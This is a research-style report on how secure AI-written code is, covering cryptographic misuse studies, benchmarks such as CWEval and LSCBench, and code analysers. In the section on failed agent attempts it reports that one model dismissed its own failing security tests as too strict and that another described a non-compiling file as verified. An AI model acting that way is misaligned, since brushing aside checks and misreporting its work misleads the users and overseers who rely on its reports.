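The researchers excluded programs that used other library functions, which affects some of these rates. For certificate checking, 66 programs compiled, but only 27 supplied their own certificate check. Some of the other 39 may have relied on Java's built-in check, which is usually safer, so the 100% rate applies only to programs that replaced it. Excluding programs can also hide mistakes. Two of the random-number programs used Java's ordinary, predictable random function, and the researchers removed them for using the wrong interface instead of counting them as misuse.

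In some responses, GPT-4 wrote code that used MD5, a broken hash function, and then recommended the stronger SHA-256 in the explanation below it. Mousavi and colleagues graded only the code, since many developers copy it without reading the rest.

A study of more than two thousand open-source Java projects, used here as a measure of human-written code, found that projects used the cryptography library 3.9 times on average and misused it in 2.5 of those uses, or 64%. Of the programs GPT-4 wrote for the cryptographic tasks, 62% contained misuse. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of library uses and the second a share of programs, but GPT-4 was clearly not much better than the code it had learned from.

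### The same Java tasks in 2026

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* tested two newer models, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.5, on the 36 tasks for these 12 functions, 30 times each. The table compares their results with GPT-4's on the same tasks.

| | GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs requested | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Compiled and used the expected functions | 880 | 973 | 1,019 |
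| Of these, with misuse | 580 (65.9%) | 569 (58.5%) | 373 (36.6%) |
| Of all requested, compiled as expected with no misuse found | 300 (27.8%) | 404 (37.4%) | 646 (59.8%) |

The misuse rate in the second-to-last row excludes programs that don't compile, so a model can have a lower rate because its code doesn't compile on tasks it would otherwise have got wrong. The last row corrects for this. By that measure, GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-4.

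Both newer models did much better on some functions than on others. Llama's programs for public-key encryption and signatures contained no misuse, but every valid program it wrote for these six functions did: shared-key encryption, message authentication codes, key derivation, TLS sockets, name checking and certificate checking. Those six account for more than three quarters of its total misuse.

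GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in public-key encryption, signatures or random numbers, but it made many mistakes in key derivation, key storage and TLS sockets. Those first three functions considerably lower its average misuse rate. In the other nine functions, about half of its valid programs contained misuse, so a developer's risk depends heavily on the task.

The researchers point out that the harder functions require several decisions that the request doesn't mention. Deriving a key from a password, for example, takes a salt, an iteration count and a safe way to obtain the password. A signature program mainly needs a long enough key, and both newer models used one every time.

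### How far the comparison holds

Both Java studies used the same tasks and definitions of misuse, which makes this the best available comparison over time, but the method changed in several ways. The later study required the models to write one complete Java class with a main function to test it. It also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, so the model answered without first working through the problem, though users may well leave reasoning on. The newer models may also have learned from GPT-4's programs, which had been public since the first study, but it is hard to say whether that would have helped.

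One author assigned all the later labels, reading every valid program before looking at CryptoGuard's results, then comparing the two and settling each disagreement. This guards against copying the tool's mistakes, but nobody else labelled the programs independently, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed. A consistently strict or lenient reviewer would have affected the results for both newer models alike. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable because different people labelled its programs.

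Thirty answers to one prompt are also weaker evidence than answers to 30 different tasks. To account for this, the researchers resampled whole functions instead of single programs when they measured how much adding security material to the prompt lowered misuse. In the comparison with GPT-4, the drop from 66% to 37% is large enough to suggest real progress, but another set of 12 functions could have given a noticeably different figure.

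A program with no detected misuse can also be insecure. The list of 13 misuse types used in the later study doesn't include encryption without authentication. *Many Repairs, One Direction*, a follow-up from the same research group, gives its rules for ten of the types. CBC and CTR modes pass these rules even if the program doesn't detect tampering. Version 3 of the encryption example, which used CTR without authentication, would therefore count as secure if its key was random. The rules also allow 1,000 iterations for deriving a key from a password, although the study's own secure examples use 100,000.

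### Are the hard-coded passwords just placeholders?

Some of the misuse may come from how the researchers worded their prompts. A program that has to run by itself needs a password, and the easiest way to supply one is to write it into the code. A developer might replace it before using the program. All 59 of GPT-4's key-storage programs contained such a password, even though Mousavi and colleagues had not asked for a self-contained demonstration.

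In GPT-4's detailed results, at least 421 of the 880 programs (48%) would still contain misuse even if every constant or predictable key and every hard-coded password were a harmless placeholder. These programs had other flaws, such as using ECB, fixed starting values, predictable salts or short keys, or failing to check the server's name. A demonstration might hard-code a password because it has no user to supply one, but it can generate its own salt.

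The objection about placeholder passwords carries more weight for GPT-5.5. The model still had many faults in key derivation and key storage, which both start with a password, and the paper reports results by function without separating placeholder passwords from other faults. Placeholder passwords would not explain the faults in its TLS socket code.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* gave five small open models 200 prompts, 30 times each, in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, and checked each program for one type of misuse. When the type was a hard-coded password, only 14% to 37% of the programs were secure, the lowest share of any type for four of the five models. The check was not hard to pass, since it accepted a password typed by the user or read from the computer's settings. When the type was a broken hash function, 74% to 94% were secure. Like GPT-5.5, these far smaller models were better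 at choosing an algorithm than at handling secrets.

### Rust: two serious faults in 56 programs

Elsayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt text. They used two forms of authenticated encryption, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, and four wordings of the request. Ten runs of each combination gave

3 models × 2 ciphers × 4 wordings × 10 runs = 240 programs.

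In one study, only 56 of 240 AI-generated Rust code samples (23.3%) compiled. The most common reason for failure was a call to a library function that doesn't exist. The researchers' own analyser, written to find cryptographic faults in Rust, flagged 32 of the 56 (57%). CodeQL, a general-purpose analyser, reported two faults, both false alarms.

The 57% is mostly about error handling. In Rust, a function that can fail returns either a result or an error. A programmer can handle both cases or call `unwrap()`, which takes the result if there is one and stops the program if there isn't:

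```
text = cipher.decrypt(nonce, message).unwrap()
```

If someone has altered the message, decryption fails and all 32 flagged programs stop. The encryption has still done its job, since the attacker learns nothing and the program doesn't accept the altered text. Stopping is normal behaviour in a small demonstration, but it is a real weakness in a server, because an attacker could shut the server down by sending it a damaged message.

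Two of the 32 also had a serious cryptographic fault. One reused a nonce, and the other used the phrase "an example very very secret key." as its key. The library accepts this phrase because, with the full stop, it has exactly the 32 characters the cipher needs. Two out of 56 is 3.6% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 12.1%).

This rate is much lower than in the Java studies partly because of the prompts. Every prompt named an authenticated cipher and the library to use, so the models had little room to choose ECB or leave out authentication. Two of the four prompt wordings also brought up how to generate keys and nonces. The analyser may also have missed some faults, since it found only 14 of the 18 planted in a separate test.

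The 56 programs are also less varied than 56 independent ones would be. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so repeated runs of one prompt tend to give similar code. DeepSeek Coder's 20 successes came from just two AES prompts, each of which succeeded in all ten runs. The study therefore has closer to a handful of distinct programs for each model than 20 independent ones, and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

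The paper also miscalculates compilation rates by model and cipher, dividing by 60 programs for each pair when the design gives 40. Eighteen of GPT-4o's 40 AES programs compiled, which is 45%, not the 30% the paper reports. None of the ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs from GPT-4o or DeepSeek Coder compiled, while 15 of Gemini's 40 did.

### CIPHER and three ways of asking

CIPHER tests whether asking for security helps. Manolov and colleagues wrote three versions of the request for each of its 150 Python tasks. The insecure version includes bad advice, such as turning off certificate validation for compatibility. The neutral version doesn't mention security. The secure version calls for good practice and forbids known mistakes. Seven models answered each request five times, producing 15,750 programs. An AI judge, GPT-4o, then checked each program for faults.

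The table shows the share of programs in which the judge found at least one fault, starting with the model that had the lowest rate under secure wording.

| Model | Secure wording | Neutral wording | Insecure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72.8% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 73.3% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
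| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| All seven | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |

Secure wording lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points compared with neutral wording. For GPT-5.1 Codex, the rate was higher with secure wording than with insecure wording. Manolov and colleagues found that secure wording often removed the fault it mentioned but left others in place. For example, a model told to avoid a fixed starting value might use a random one and still leave out authentication. With secure wording, the models' rates ranged from 51.3% to 88.2%. The paper's impact statement gives this range as 56% to 89%, but those figures are the models' averages over all three wordings.

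Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged the most faults per program, at 1.46, and the small Qwen model averaged the fewest, at 0.73. CIPHER did not check whether the programs worked or were complete. A longer program with more features gives the judge more places to find a fault, so the ranking may partly reflect how much code each model wrote.

The label "no authentication" appeared 4,332 times, about a quarter of all the faults the judge found. The Java list doesn't include this omission, so the Java studies probably understate how often AI-written encryption is unsafe. But CIPHER may overstate it, because the judge had explicit instructions to flag missing authentication and received only the code, not the request. The benchmark's rules excuse the omission if the request leaves authentication to another part of the system, but the judge could not check for this.

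Weak random generators were rarer, with 312 findings, and 237 of those came from CodeLlama, the oldest model in the group. GPT-5.1 had five. Together with GPT-5.5's lack of errors on the Java random-number tasks, this suggests that newer models usually choose the right generator when they need one. They still wrote predictable salts and fixed keys, which happens when the code doesn't call a generator at all.

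### How reliable is the AI judge?

To check the judge, Manolov and colleagues compared its labels with expert ones for 210 programs. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on a share *a* of the cases and would agree on a share *e* by chance, then

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.772, which researchers usually call substantial agreement, and its accuracy was 85.65%. Experts rejected about 13% of the faults the judge reported, and the judge missed about 15% of the faults the experts found. These errors roughly cancel out in a total count, but they could still distort the result for a single model or type of fault.

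The audit covered 210 programs, or 1.3% of those judged across all seven models. The paper gives the share as 9.33%, which is correct only for one model's 2,250 programs. Manolov and colleagues argue that judging errors affect every model in the same way, so comparisons between models should hold. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o might make related mistakes when it judges other GPT models. An audit of this size could easily miss such a bias.

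### Comparing across languages and models

The rates from the four studies are not directly comparable. An AES program in CTR mode with a random key and nonce but no authentication would satisfy the Java studies' rules but fail CIPHER's. A program that stops when decryption fails counts as faulty in the Rust study, but the Java list does not cover it. Each study also uses a different denominator. The Java and Rust rates exclude programs that do not compile, while CIPHER counts every answer.

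The programming language may also matter. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study by Kharma and colleagues, which found that cryptographic weaknesses were most frequent in Java and Python, whereas memory errors were most frequent in C and C++. That difference may reflect what people use each language for as much as it reflects the models. *Many Repairs, One Direction* tested models on similar tasks in four languages and found that no language was consistently the safest. For Llama-3.1-8B, 54% of Java programs and 70% of Python programs were secure, compared with 56% and 32% for CodeGemma-7B. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's rates differed by at most about two percentage points across the four languages.

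Newer models have superseded all the ones tested in these studies. The most recent model tested was GPT-5.5, and *Many Repairs, One Direction* had already used its successor, GPT-5.6, to prepare training examples. The 36.6% figure is therefore the latest measurement on these tasks, but it doesn't show how today's best models perform. It also reflects one answer per request, whereas a coding agent can compile, run and revise its code.

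### Code that compiles may still not work

None of the four studies ran functional tests on its programs. In the later Java study, a program counted as valid if it used the expected library functions and compiled, sometimes after the researchers had added missing imports or error handling. Such a program can still fail when run. For example, Java programs specify a cipher by writing its name as text, so a misspelled name compiles but causes an error at run time. In the Rust study, a program counted as successful if it compiled without errors, and CIPHER did not require programs to compile.

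*Many Repairs, One Direction* checked that each program compiled and made the necessary library calls in a sensible order, instead of running it. Running the programs would have been difficult because each one had its own inputs and outputs. In an AI-assisted review of 500 of the models' programs, only 76 were judged suitable for a reusable functional test.

Many of the programs with misuse would probably have worked, since ECB, a constant salt and a missing name check don't change the normal result. But some would have failed for unrelated reasons, and a user would have noticed and asked for a correction. Misuse could therefore be more or less common among working programs than among compiled ones.

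## What do hidden security tests find in AI-written code that works?

On short exercises, 13% to 28% of the programs from the newest leading models work but fail a security test. On larger tasks built from real vulnerabilities, 56% to 75% do. To get these figures, researchers give a model a request that describes what a program should do but never mentions security. They then run two sets of tests on the program, one to check that it works and one to attack it. The model has no access to either set before it answers.

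The studies of cryptographic misuse left open whether the insecure programs worked at all, and running both sets of tests settles that.

### Counting programs that work but are insecure

Models give different answers to the same request, so researchers often collect several programs for each task. Suppose a model writes *n* programs, of which *p* pass the functional tests and *b* pass both sets. If someone draws *k* of the *n* programs at random, the chance that at least one works is

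func@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* programs fail. Putting *b* in place of *p* gives func-sec@*k*, the chance that at least one program both works and is secure. Researchers average each measure over all tasks and subtract to get the functionality-security gap:

gap(*k*) = func@*k* − func-sec@*k*.

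A second measure, the conditional vulnerability rate, is the share of working programs that fail the security tests. It equals (*p* − *b*) / *p*, with *p* and *b* each summed over the tasks.

Here is an example with two tasks and ten programs for each:

| | Programs | Work | Work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Task B | 10 | 7 | 1 |

With one attempt, func@1 is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.80, and func-sec@1 is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35, a gap of 0.45. Nine of the 16 working programs are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 56%.

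With five attempts, the gap falls to 0.25. Any five programs for task A include at least one that works and is secure, because only four of the ten are insecure or don't work. Five programs chosen at random for task B include the only secure one half the time. Averaged over the two tasks, func-sec@5 is 0.75, while func@5 is 1.

Extra attempts help a user only if they can recognise the secure program. Someone who runs five programs for task B will see several that work and have no reason to prefer the secure one. The gap at one attempt is therefore closer to ordinary use, while a larger *k* shows whether the model can write a secure version at all.

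The gap also has a weakness as a measure, because a model whose programs never work has a gap of zero. A model can also become more secure without narrowing its gap if it starts to solve tasks it used to fail.

### Thirty-two models on short exercises

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 exercises for this kind of test, covering 31 weakness types in MITRE's CWE catalogue. Of these, 108 are in Python, JavaScript, C++, C or Go, and the other 11 deal with memory errors in C. The model receives the start of a source file, which gives a function's name and inputs and a comment describing what it should do, and writes the rest. Each exercise has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security tests. Together they show that a secure solution exists and that the security tests can distinguish it from an insecure one.

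In October 2026, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* applied these exercises to 32 models from seven families. The researchers used 100 programs per exercise from each model:

32 × 119 × 100 = 380,800 programs.

The comparison covers three successive releases from each model family. With one attempt, the newest flagship models had gaps ranging from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap changed from the first flagship to the newest.

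| Family | First and newest flagship | Change in the gap at one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 points |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) |

OpenAI's three releases span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six, so the table does not rank the companies by how quickly their models improved.

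Working code from Google's newer Gemini model was less likely to be vulnerable, although the gap between the share of exercises solved and the share solved securely barely changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 69% of the exercises in one attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94%, while the share solved securely rose by about as much. The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the gap divided by the share solved, therefore fell from roughly 44% to 30%.

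Most of OpenAI's progress in narrowing the gap came with GPT-5 in August 2025, which had a gap of about 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 months later, had a slightly wider one. The company's cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types with the highest rates. Across all families, nine of the 22 comparisons between a flagship and a smaller model in the same family showed a significant difference, and in eight of those the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at one attempt was about five points narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

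### Smarter, but not safer?

An earlier study of the same exercises, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten programs per exercise. At ten attempts, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout.

Between the first and last versions tested, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. These changes are too large to call marginal, as the paper does. Its figure of about five points covers only one early step, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Llama's gap did not change significantly, which Cannavale and colleagues took as a sign that models with downloadable weights were not improving. But in the larger study, the gap narrowed for all five of the other such families tested.

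The two studies therefore differ mostly in emphasis. In both, the newest versions of GPT and its main rivals wrote secure, working code more often than the first versions did, but no model family closed the gap. GPT's gap was also similar in size in the two studies. With one attempt, it fell from 0.36 to 0.14 in the earlier study and from 0.30 to 0.13 in the later one.

Some of the improvement may have come from training on CWEval's exercises, since CWEval appeared before most of these models. That cannot explain the faults that remained, some of which hardly changed in any model family.

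### Old faults and new ones

The most common fault was log injection. A program that records visitors' messages in a log should remove line breaks first, because otherwise a visitor can forge a separate entry. Nearly every working program from every model left the line breaks in. Leaving line breaks in the headers that a web server sends, which allows HTTP response splitting, was almost as common.

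Both repairs take a single step, so the models probably don't omit them for lack of programming skill. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against response splitting, but its successor lost part of that gain.

Newer models also introduced faults that older ones had avoided. In one exercise, models had to write a function that searches a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text. This allows more flexible searches, but some regular expressions take an enormous time to match, so a hostile caller can use one to tie up the program.

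Cannavale and colleagues saw something similar in C and C++. On exercises about reading memory outside its proper limits, every working program from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was secure, while every one from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was insecure. They attributed this to the newer models' more elaborate low-level code. But several weakness types have only one or two exercises, so a jump from 0% to 100% insecure can mean that a model changed its approach to a single problem.

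*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* discusses only one cryptographic weakness, CWE-347, which is improper checking of a signature. The exercise involves signed tokens like those that websites issue at login. A test can detect the fault by running the program and giving it a token made with an algorithm it should refuse. The insecure programs, which were common in Go and C and rare in Python, checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from the HMAC family, a widely used type of MAC. This is milder than accepting an unsigned token because a forger would still need the key, so a failed security test does not always mean that an attacker could do damage.

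Both OpenAI model lines and both Google model lines improved at checking signatures, but no model family with downloadable weights made a comparable gain. This was the only weakness on which the two groups clearly differed.

### Real vulnerabilities in whole projects

CWEval's exercises need about ten lines of code each, according to Wu and colleagues, whose Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench) uses much longer tasks. It is based on 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly catalogued flaws in real software and 35 that security experts based on flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, a coding agent has three separate tasks, which are to rewrite the affected functions (155 missing lines on average), the affected files (1,782) or a larger part of the project (4,120).

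A benchmark like this depends on its tests, and the five experts rejected many of the existing ones. Some had searched the source code for a telltale word, so a program could pass by including that word in a comment. The experts, helped by an AI agent, wrote new tests that attack the running program and observe what happens. To be accepted, the tests had to give the right verdict on four known programs:

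| Program | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| The original, with the vulnerability | Works, but insecure |
| The original, with the official fix | Works and secure |
| The vulnerable original, with the fix pasted in as comments | Insecure |
| The project with the code still missing | Neither |

The descriptions given to the agents also had to be written carefully, because a stray phrase could reveal the fix or require the flaw. One AI agent drafted them without seeing the fix, a second agent with access to the fix removed hints of the fix or the flaw, and an expert checked every clause. Of the 326 vulnerabilities that entered the process, 247 passed every check, and the experts chose the final 150 from these.

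Six models attempted all 450 tasks once, with their highest reasoning settings and no internet access.

| Model | Worked | Worked and secure | Share of working programs that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
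| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

The top two models differ by only two tasks (113 and 111), too small a gap to rank them. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filters rejected them. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of working programs but the lowest share of secure ones, so ranking by functional tests alone would have put the least secure model first.

Wu and colleagues include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions. The model ranked in the middle of the table, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

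Success on one version of a vulnerability did little to predict success on the others. Claude Fable 5 produced secure, working code at all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities. The models also succeeded on different tasks. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, but all six did so for only 19.

Every model produced a smaller share of working programs on larger tasks, but the effect on security was mixed. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure was 20.0% on the smallest tasks and 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its flaw, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own design. They write that the share of working, secure programs was flat or rising for every model, but their detailed figures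 show a fall from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and smaller falls for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Their explanation may therefore fit GPT-5.6 Sol better than the other models.

### One choice that the functional tests cannot see

Kimi-K3's Java importer passed the agent's own 33 checks and all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because of how it read YAML, a common data format. The description said the program should read each file in an uploaded archive as YAML but did not specify a method. Kimi-K3 used the library's default reader, which creates any program object named in the file. The security tests uploaded archives that named objects an importer has no reason to create. Three of these attacks created a new file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an outside address.

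Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 chose the same default reader, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a restricted one that refuses such objects.

In a second Java task, the program has to attach a storage device by running a system command built from stored text, such as the device's location. It can pass the pieces to the operating system as a list, or join them into one line for a command shell to interpret. Both work, but the shell version lets someone who controls the stored text add their own command. Four models used the list and two used the shell. Claude Fable 5 gave the security reason in its explanation unprompted.

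Agents avoided memory errors most often and almost never got unstated policies right, and this difference also shows up in single tasks. In one task from an image library, a list of references may be empty. Five of the six models checked for an empty list before reading from it, as careful programmers do in any loop. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the check, and its program crashed on malformed images.

In another task, from a program that runs AI models, the code fetches whatever is at an address supplied by the user. Some addresses point to files on the server's own disk. The official fix allows only files inside one folder, a rule missing from the task description. None of the six models added this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests. The agent had tried the function on local files, but only on ones inside the permitted folder.

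Some results fit this contrast less well. Agents avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts, about as often as they avoided memory errors. They avoided code injection, in which a program runs outside text as part of its own code, in only 4.9%. Wu and colleagues place both kinds of injection in the same family, and the rule against running untrusted code hardly depends on the business the program serves, so unstated policies are probably one of several sources of difficulty.

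### How the agents failed

The experts also read the records of 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model, to find out what had gone wrong. These included programs that did not work. Each model had its own pattern:

- Kimi-K3 did what the description spelled out and little else. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict.
- GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.
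- GLM-5.3 tended to allow an action when the description was ambiguous, and sometimes wrote a security check that nothing in the program called.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro often stopped before building the program. In the importer task, it described its file as verified although the file did not compile.
- Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed on execution, with programs that froze or ran too slowly.

Code reproduced from memory can skew public benchmark results in either direction. A model that saw a CWEval exercise in training could look more secure than it is, while one that saw an old version of a real project could look less secure because it learned the flawed code. A user who asks for something new would not get those memorized flaws, but one who asks for a familiar component might.

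Taking more steps did not make up for these habits. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task on average and had the most secure solutions. For most models, secure and insecure programs of the same size took about the same number of steps, so the difference in security probably came from choices made while writing the code rather than from extra checking afterwards.

### Why the rates differ so much

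In the two main tests, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs on CWEval worked but were insecure, compared with 64% on LSCBench. Among working programs only, the rates of insecure code on other benchmarks fall between those on CWEval and LSCBench.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Model | Working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One short function | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 30% |
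| BaxBench | The server side of a web application | Several | About half |
| DualGauge, in Python | A program from a description alone | GPT-5 | 62% |
| LSCBench | Part of a real project | Claude Fable 5 | 72% |

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports the figure for BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks, based on its attacks on applications that had passed the functional tests. DualGauge, which Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) present in *DUALGAUGE*, has 307 tasks written as plain descriptions, with no code or function names to start from.

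Much of the spread comes from how researchers chose the tasks. Every LSCBench task makes it easy to repeat a mistake that real programmers made. When choosing among public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured those in larger projects whose fixes changed more files and lines. Their 72% is therefore a failure rate on difficult, security-critical code. It does not mean that 72% of everyday AI-written code is vulnerable, since much of that code never handles hostile input.

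Results also depend on how the tests are scored. LSCBench has an average of 6.8 security tests per task, and a program must pass all of them. This rule can lower scores considerably. In DualGauge, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests in Python but passed every security test for only 34.5% of the tasks. The strict rule is reasonable because an attacker needs only one way in, but under it, a benchmark with more tests per task will tend to report lower scores.

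DualGauge also conflicts with LSCBench on how well models write working code. In DualGauge, GPT-5's Python programs passed all the functional tests for only 38.6% of tasks and all the functional and security tests for 14.8%, the best joint result of any model tested without an agent. Most functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined came from the form in which the program returned its answer, not from the underlying computation. The task description often had not specified the form that the tests expected. The low functional score therefore reflects vague task descriptions more than the models' ability to program.

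Agents did not reliably help on these tasks. OpenAI's Codex reached 24.3% joint success in Python, while OpenHands reached 9.5% with the same model, GPT-5.4. OpenHands spent over half of its actions searching for files and instructions in an empty folder. This result may not carry over to LSCBench, which gives agents a real project to work in.

The two studies also describe the insecure code differently. In LSCBench, Kimi-K3's programs often had no defence at all. Patir and colleagues examined ten DualGauge failures in which a program had mishandled hostile input, and nine of the ten programs contained a defence that covered only some attacks. A reviewer could see the partial defence and assume it was sufficient.

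DualGauge also reaches its verdicts less directly, using an AI judge that examines a record of what each program did. The judge needs this record because two programs may return the same answer to a hostile request even though one of them read a forbidden file on the way. Human labels agreed with about 91% of the passes the judge gave, and it passed about 89% of the cases that people had passed. It erred slightly towards calling secure behaviour insecure. This accuracy is adequate for comparing models but unreliable for judging a single program.

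A test can also be too narrow if it checks for only one form of protection, because a program that protects itself by other means could fail. Wu and colleagues found such a test in the published code of SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks built from real security fixes. The test checks whether the program calls a particular protective function. SusVibes's creators had revised tests to reduce this problem, and a single example doesn't show how common it is.

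A commercially funded study agrees with the academic ones. SecurityBrief reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models wrote working code in 83% to 95% of cases, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of cases produced code that both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task targeted. These ranges imply that at least about 57% of each model's working code was insecure. Checkmarx, which sells software security products, paid for the study and said that it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

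### What a passed security test leaves open

A program that passes LSCBench's security tests has resisted a few attacks on one known weakness. It may have others, so the share of programs with no vulnerability at all could be lower than 25% even on these tasks. Choosing difficult tasks makes AI-written code look worse than it is in everyday use. The narrow tests have the opposite effect, and none of these studies measures how far the two offset each other.

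The evidence on cryptography is even thinner. LSCBench draws on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and none of the 24 types it covers is cryptographic. Code that reused a nonce or left out authentication throughout a project could still count as secure if it resisted the attack in the tests. Wu and colleagues found that adding one sentence about security to the request raised the joint rate by 15 to 21 points for three of four models, but that result doesn't cover encryption either.

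A benchmark could include the tampering and nonce tests described earlier. However, the results above don't show how often AI-written encryption works and passes the user's test but leaves the message open to tampering.

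## What can code analysers, AI reviewers and proofs catch?

Code analysers, AI reviewers and proofs can catch many faults that leave every output correct, because they examine the program, not just its output. For example, a constant key is visible in the code, even though a test can't distinguish it from any other key. But an analyser needs a rule and a proof needs a stated property, so someone has to know what secure code would do. An AI reviewer can work without either, but is less reliable.

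### Tracing a key back to a constant

CryptoGuard, the analyser used in both Java studies of AI-written code, checks 16 rules, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*, list. One forbids constant or predictable keys. This simplified Java program breaks it:

```
1  make_key(phrase):
2      return SecretKeySpec(bytes(phrase), "AES")
3
4  encrypt(text):
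5      key = make_key("winter-harbor-42")
6      cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM")
7      cipher.init(ENCRYPT, key)
8      return cipher.nonce() + cipher.doFinal(text)
```

The phrase has 16 characters, the right length for a 128-bit key, so the program works. CryptoGuard starts at line 2, where SecretKeySpec turns bytes into a key, and works backwards:

1. The bytes come from the variable "phrase".
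2. That variable is an input to make_key, so its value comes from whoever calls make_key.
3. Line 5 calls make_key with a quoted phrase.
4. A quoted phrase is a constant, so the program breaks the rule.

Programmers call this backward slicing. It finds the fault without running the program, and would do so even if the two functions were in different files.

If line 5 read the phrase from a settings file instead, the trace would end at the file with no constant to report. That result is correct if every customer chooses a different phrase, but wrong if the company ships the same file to everybody. The code is identical in both cases, so no analysis of the code alone can distinguish them.

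### Describing what is allowed

CryptoGuard's rules describe insecure code. CogniCrypt, another analyser for Java, has rules that describe secure code, and it reports anything that departs from them. Experts write the rules in a special language called CrySL. A simplified rule for digital signatures might look like this:

```
Signature
    algorithm:  one from an approved list
    key:        securely generated
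    calls:      getInstance, initSign, update (once or more), sign
```

CogniCrypt treats the last line as a set of states. Each call moves the signature object from one state to the next, and the analyser reports a call that comes out of order or a function that ends before making all the required calls. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that breaks all three lines of such a rule by using an outdated hash function and a short key, and never calling "sign".

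Any functional test would fail because of that missing call, since the function returns no signature. Other missing steps leave the output intact. For example, Java's function for preparing a password for key derivation has a version that takes no salt, and CrySL's rules forbid that version.

### What the rules leave out

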